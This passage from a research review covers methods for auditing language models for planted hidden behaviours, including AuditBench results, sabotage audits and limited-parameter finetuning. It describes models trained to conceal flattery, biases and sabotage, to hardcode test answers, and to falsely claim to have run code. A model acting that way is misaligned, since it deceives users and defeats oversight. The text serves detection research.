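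This result is less impressive than it sounds, because four independent runs, each with a 13% chance of success, would have a 43% chance of including at least one success ($1 - 0.87^4$). If the researchers combined many more than four runs, either the agents tended to fail together or the combined answer often left out a correct answer that one of them had found. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on a new game.

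*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a much wider range of flaws. The researchers built 56 models by combining 14 behaviours with two methods of planting them and two methods of training the models to hide them. The behaviours included flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers gave each model 50 scenarios designed to bring out its planted behaviour, and all 56 showed that behaviour more strongly than the unaltered model did.

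The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could hold ordinary conversations with each target and use one additional tool. At the end of each run it listed ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. Each percentage below comes from 896 runs, 16 on each target.

| Additional tool | What it does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper | The target continues raw text instead of answering a user | 58.0% |
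| User sampling, with a helper | The target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | The target continues an answer whose first words are already written | 51.6% |
| None | Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Petri | Gives the agent conversations from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Alters the target's internal activity to make its answers more honest | 22.3% |

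The helper was another language model that wrote a varied set of prompts. Without the helper, the top three tools did no better than ordinary conversation, at 34.5% to 35.0%. The agent never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped in some cases. One model was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when a user discussed specific legislation. On one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without the autoencoder and 8 of 16 with it. Features about regulation and criticism of government prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. Another model cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the answers to tests. The autoencoder showed features about competitive programming, but the agent still asked only general questions about puzzles and code.

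Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap, because a tool can provide relevant evidence without helping the agent reach the right conclusion. Honesty steering also produced misleading evidence. The models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

A tool may score low only because that version of it was badly built. *AuditBench*'s honesty steering found 35% to 39% of the behaviours in two groups of models trained on documents. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) redesigned the steering and found 83% to 91% in the same groups, compared with 42% to 44% without steering.

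### Free questions and a much larger search

Auditors of language models have more freedom to choose what to test than participants in most of the earlier studies had. In the bar-exam study, people saw eight predictions and couldn't request more. An auditor who suspects that a model favours films can ask it about gardening and see whether it recommends a film. Another difference is that the human teams in the 2025 game were researchers, whereas most participants in the lending surveys had little or no experience with machine learning.

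But the auditors have far more possibilities to consider, because nobody gives them a list like the five named attributes that participants judged for the Peeky and Stretchy classifier. One *AuditBench* model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary conversation, since it had no reason to pose as an Anthropic employee. When the agent used user sampling, which makes the model write the user's messages, the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

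The scoring is stricter than in many of the lending studies, where general suspicion could raise a participant's score. *Distill to Detect* (2026) uses the *AuditBench* investigator to look for planted preferences, such as one for owls or for Fanta, and counts a success only if the final report names the preference. A report that the model "seems biased" counts as a failure. But *AuditBench* allows ten guesses, so an agent could find some behaviours without evidence by listing common faults, such as flattery.

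Including harmless models in an audit helps check for this kind of guessing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person and an AI agent worked together to audit five models. They identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. Picking three of the five at random would give the same result one time in ten. The task was also easier than the 2025 game because the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

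In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted biases closer to those in the lending studies. Their models answered multiple-choice medical questions. Some favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, some aggressive treatment for young patients, and others low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor began with ten answers from cases where the bias applied, then questioned the model. Across 163 models, the auditor was best at identifying the racial bias and worst at identifying the age bias.

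When limited to conversation, the auditor did better on models that mentioned the bias more often in their written reasoning (rank correlation 0.79). Interpretability tools helped with the racial bias, but honesty steering lowered the average score for the age bias by 0.21 on a five-point scale.

### Are planted behaviours realistic?

Success on planted flaws is a good guide to real audits only if real flaws are about as easy to find. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a finished model on a narrow set of texts, which can leave clues that ordinary training wouldn't. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for words that a model favours more after this training than before. For a model trained on false facts about cakes, these words clearly pointed to baking. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that the changes behind a planted behaviour are concentrated in a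 small part of the difference between the old and new weights. Both methods need a copy of the model from before the flaw appeared.

Some *AuditBench* models also repeat material from their training. The documents used to plant the behaviours describe a fictional model called PRISM-4. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examined 18,584 outputs from smaller versions of the models, and 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker. When asked what had inspired an author to write a book, a model trained to flatter users credited PRISM-4's communication style. One of *AuditBench*'s creators responded that its main results came from a larger model.

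Those results show a similar pattern, though. Text completion with a helper found over 80% of the behaviours in models trained on documents, but its advantage largely disappeared on models trained on sample conversations and trained more strongly to conceal the behaviours. On those models, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. The overall figure of 58% therefore depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviours, and some of it may come from models reciting their training documents.

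In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training more directly. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried to identify the quirk from the models' internal activity.

The results varied widely with the training method. Quirks were often among the hardest to detect when the researchers mixed them into the data for a normal stage of the model's development, which is one of the more realistic methods. They were also hard to detect in models that had learned them from another model's answers. An activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity, identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these models and 41.1% of the time in those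 trained directly. All the models were small, with about a billion parameters, so larger ones might give different results.

A flaw can be easier to find in a more realistic model. Wang and colleagues found that medical models with a racial bias revealed more about it, in both their written reasoning and their internal activity, when they had kept more of their medical knowledge. Among those with a gender bias, however, the models that had kept more of their conversational ability revealed less in their internal activity.

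Some flaws that nobody planted resemble planted quirks. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a search for spurious correlations in the training data of Tulu 3, an openly released language model. The researchers found that maths questions in a particular format led the model to add "I hope it is correct" to its answers. Like many planted quirks, this is a narrow response to a specific trigger.

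Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested one method on both planted and unplanted behaviours. They train a model on examples of a suspected behaviour while allowing only a small fraction of the trainable parameters to change. If the model already has the tendency, this small change should be enough to bring it out. They measure the result as

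$$R = \frac{e(p)}{e(1)},$$

where $e(p)$ is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after training a fraction $p$ of the parameters, and $e(1)$ is the result of training them all.

The method distinguished seven *AuditBench* models, chosen because they clearly showed their planted behaviours, from the unaltered original model. The researchers then applied it to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly released model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. An earlier search through many prompts had found this fault, but no prompts that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters trained, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0 for the other two behaviours.

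The auditor has to suspect a particular behaviour but doesn't need to know what triggers it. The Qwen comparison has another possible explanation. Developers usually train models not to insult users or recommend drugs, and that training could make those behaviours harder to teach. A test on Gemma 3, which tends to express distress in long conversations, avoids this problem by comparing distress with harmless behaviours. Gemma learned to express distress with 5% of its parameters trained, but needed at least 25% to learn to answer in Greek or fill its replies with references to birds.
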